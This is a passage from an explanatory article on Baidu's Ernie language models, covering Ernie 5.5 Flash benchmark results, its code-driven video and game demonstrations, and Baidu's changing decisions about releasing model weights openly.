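The results do show that Baidu had changed its priorities. When it released Ernie 5.0, it published no scores for long programming jobs, the main area in which its rivals were competing. According to 雷峰网, it trained the new preview on more than 14 million coding tasks whose programs could be run. The score on Humanity's Last Exam also rose in less than a year, from 25.81 for Ernie 5.0 to 46.4 for the preview, although the two versions of the test may not have contained the same questions.

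The preview had some support from outside the company. According to 钛媒体, visitors' votes gave it a score of 1,668 in Arena's web development ranking. That placed it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind much larger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The preview was therefore strong for a small model, but it did not put Ernie back in first place among Chinese models, and its rank for conversation can't be inferred from its web development score.

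### A text model that makes films

Baidu advertised Ernie 5.5 Flash for video, games and 3D models. The model handles only text, so it produces them by writing programs. In one of Baidu's demonstrations, it wrote more than 10,000 lines of code that drew a two-minute cartoon of a pelican on a bicycle, frame by frame. For three of the scenes, it used a separate image generator to make the background.

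Another demonstration took 11 hours and produced a martial arts game. The model could not see the game, so it had to detect visual faults through measurements. For instance, if a character floated above the ground, the model could write a test that compared the character's height with the ground's, then change the code until the test passed.

Ernie 5.0 generates pictures and video itself, and Baidu had criticised systems that attach a separate generator to a language model. But TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported that Baidu showed the new model planning scenes and camera moves in Blender, a 3D program, before a separate video model rendered the final footage. Baidu may still return to a single model for every medium, but for a small, cheap model it evidently preferred to use other programs to produce the visuals.

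### Why did Baidu open, close and reopen its weights?

Robin Li originally argued that only closed models offered a workable business, according to ChinaTechNews. A company that spends heavily on training has to earn the money back, and if it gives the weights away, any cloud provider can sell the same model without having paid to train it. Baidu had a further reason to favor closed models in 2023, when it was charging subscribers for Ernie 4.0 and had few strong open rivals in China.

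DeepSeek's success weakened the argument for keeping models closed, because customers could now download a good model for free and keeping a similar one closed no longer protected its price. In June 2025, Baidu opened the Ernie 4.5 family, including large models, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Baidu's page for one of these, *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, lists 424 billion parameters and suggests 16 graphics processors to run it.

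Baidu then kept its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed. VentureBeat noted that Baidu had released a small open Ernie 4.5 model for text and images just two days before unveiling Ernie 5.0. Baidu therefore gave away a model that many developers could run and charged for Ernie 5.0, which few could run themselves. Ernie 5.0 also had abilities that open rivals lacked, such as generating video, which gave Baidu another reason to keep it closed.

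Ernie 5.1 also stayed closed. The Decoder and LLM Reference both list its weights as unreleased, and Baidu's Hugging Face page is consistent with this. Shortly after the November release, an *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection appeared there beside one for Ernie 4.5, but there was none for 5.0 or 5.1. Reports that Baidu had "opened Ernie" in 2026 are therefore right only about 5.5 Flash and some specialised models.

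The preview and base versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash have different licences. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Baidu released the preview's weights under Apache 2.0 on 24 November. The base model uses Baidu's own licence, which TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) distinguishes from standard open-source licences. ChinaTechNews therefore overstated the base model's openness when it called the licence open-source. A business that wants to build on the base model should read the terms first or start from the preview instead.

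Baidu says it opened the base model so that other developers can avoid the cost of pre-training and spend their money on adapting it. Researchers also get a clean starting point for comparing training methods. The release has commercial uses too, since a company that builds on Ernie may well rent chips from Baidu's cloud. An open model can also get the attention of developers who would never have tried a closed one.

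Baidu has not necessarily given up closed models. "Flash" is the industry's usual name for a fast, cheap version, and Baidu has opened nothing as large as Ernie 5.0. Alibaba also keeps some of its largest models closed.

### Did closed weights cost Ernie 5.0 developers?

Ernie 5.0's closed weights probably hurt Baidu's standing somewhat, but the evidence is indirect. By March, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 matched Ernie 5.0's text score at about half the price, and developers could run it on their own machines. Downloadable weights would also have let Artificial Analysis run its newer tests on the Ernie 5.0 preview, which had no public API.

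Other evidence suggests that keeping Ernie closed was not the main problem. Ernie 4.5 was open from June 2025, yet 雷峰网 still wrote in November 2026 that Ernie had started early but attracted too little notice. ByteDance kept Seed 2.0 closed but overtook Ernie on Arena within weeks. Baidu's cloud platform increased its revenue from tokens about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, while both Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 were closed. Some of that revenue, however, came from other companies' models.

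The slow pace of releases is at least as good an explanation. The investors Reuters described in November complained about the lack of major upgrades to Ernie. A developer choosing a model in September could compare Ernie 5.1, from May, with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, all released since July. Open weights would have made Ernie 5.1 easier to adopt, but they would not have improved its programming ability or made it as recent as those models.
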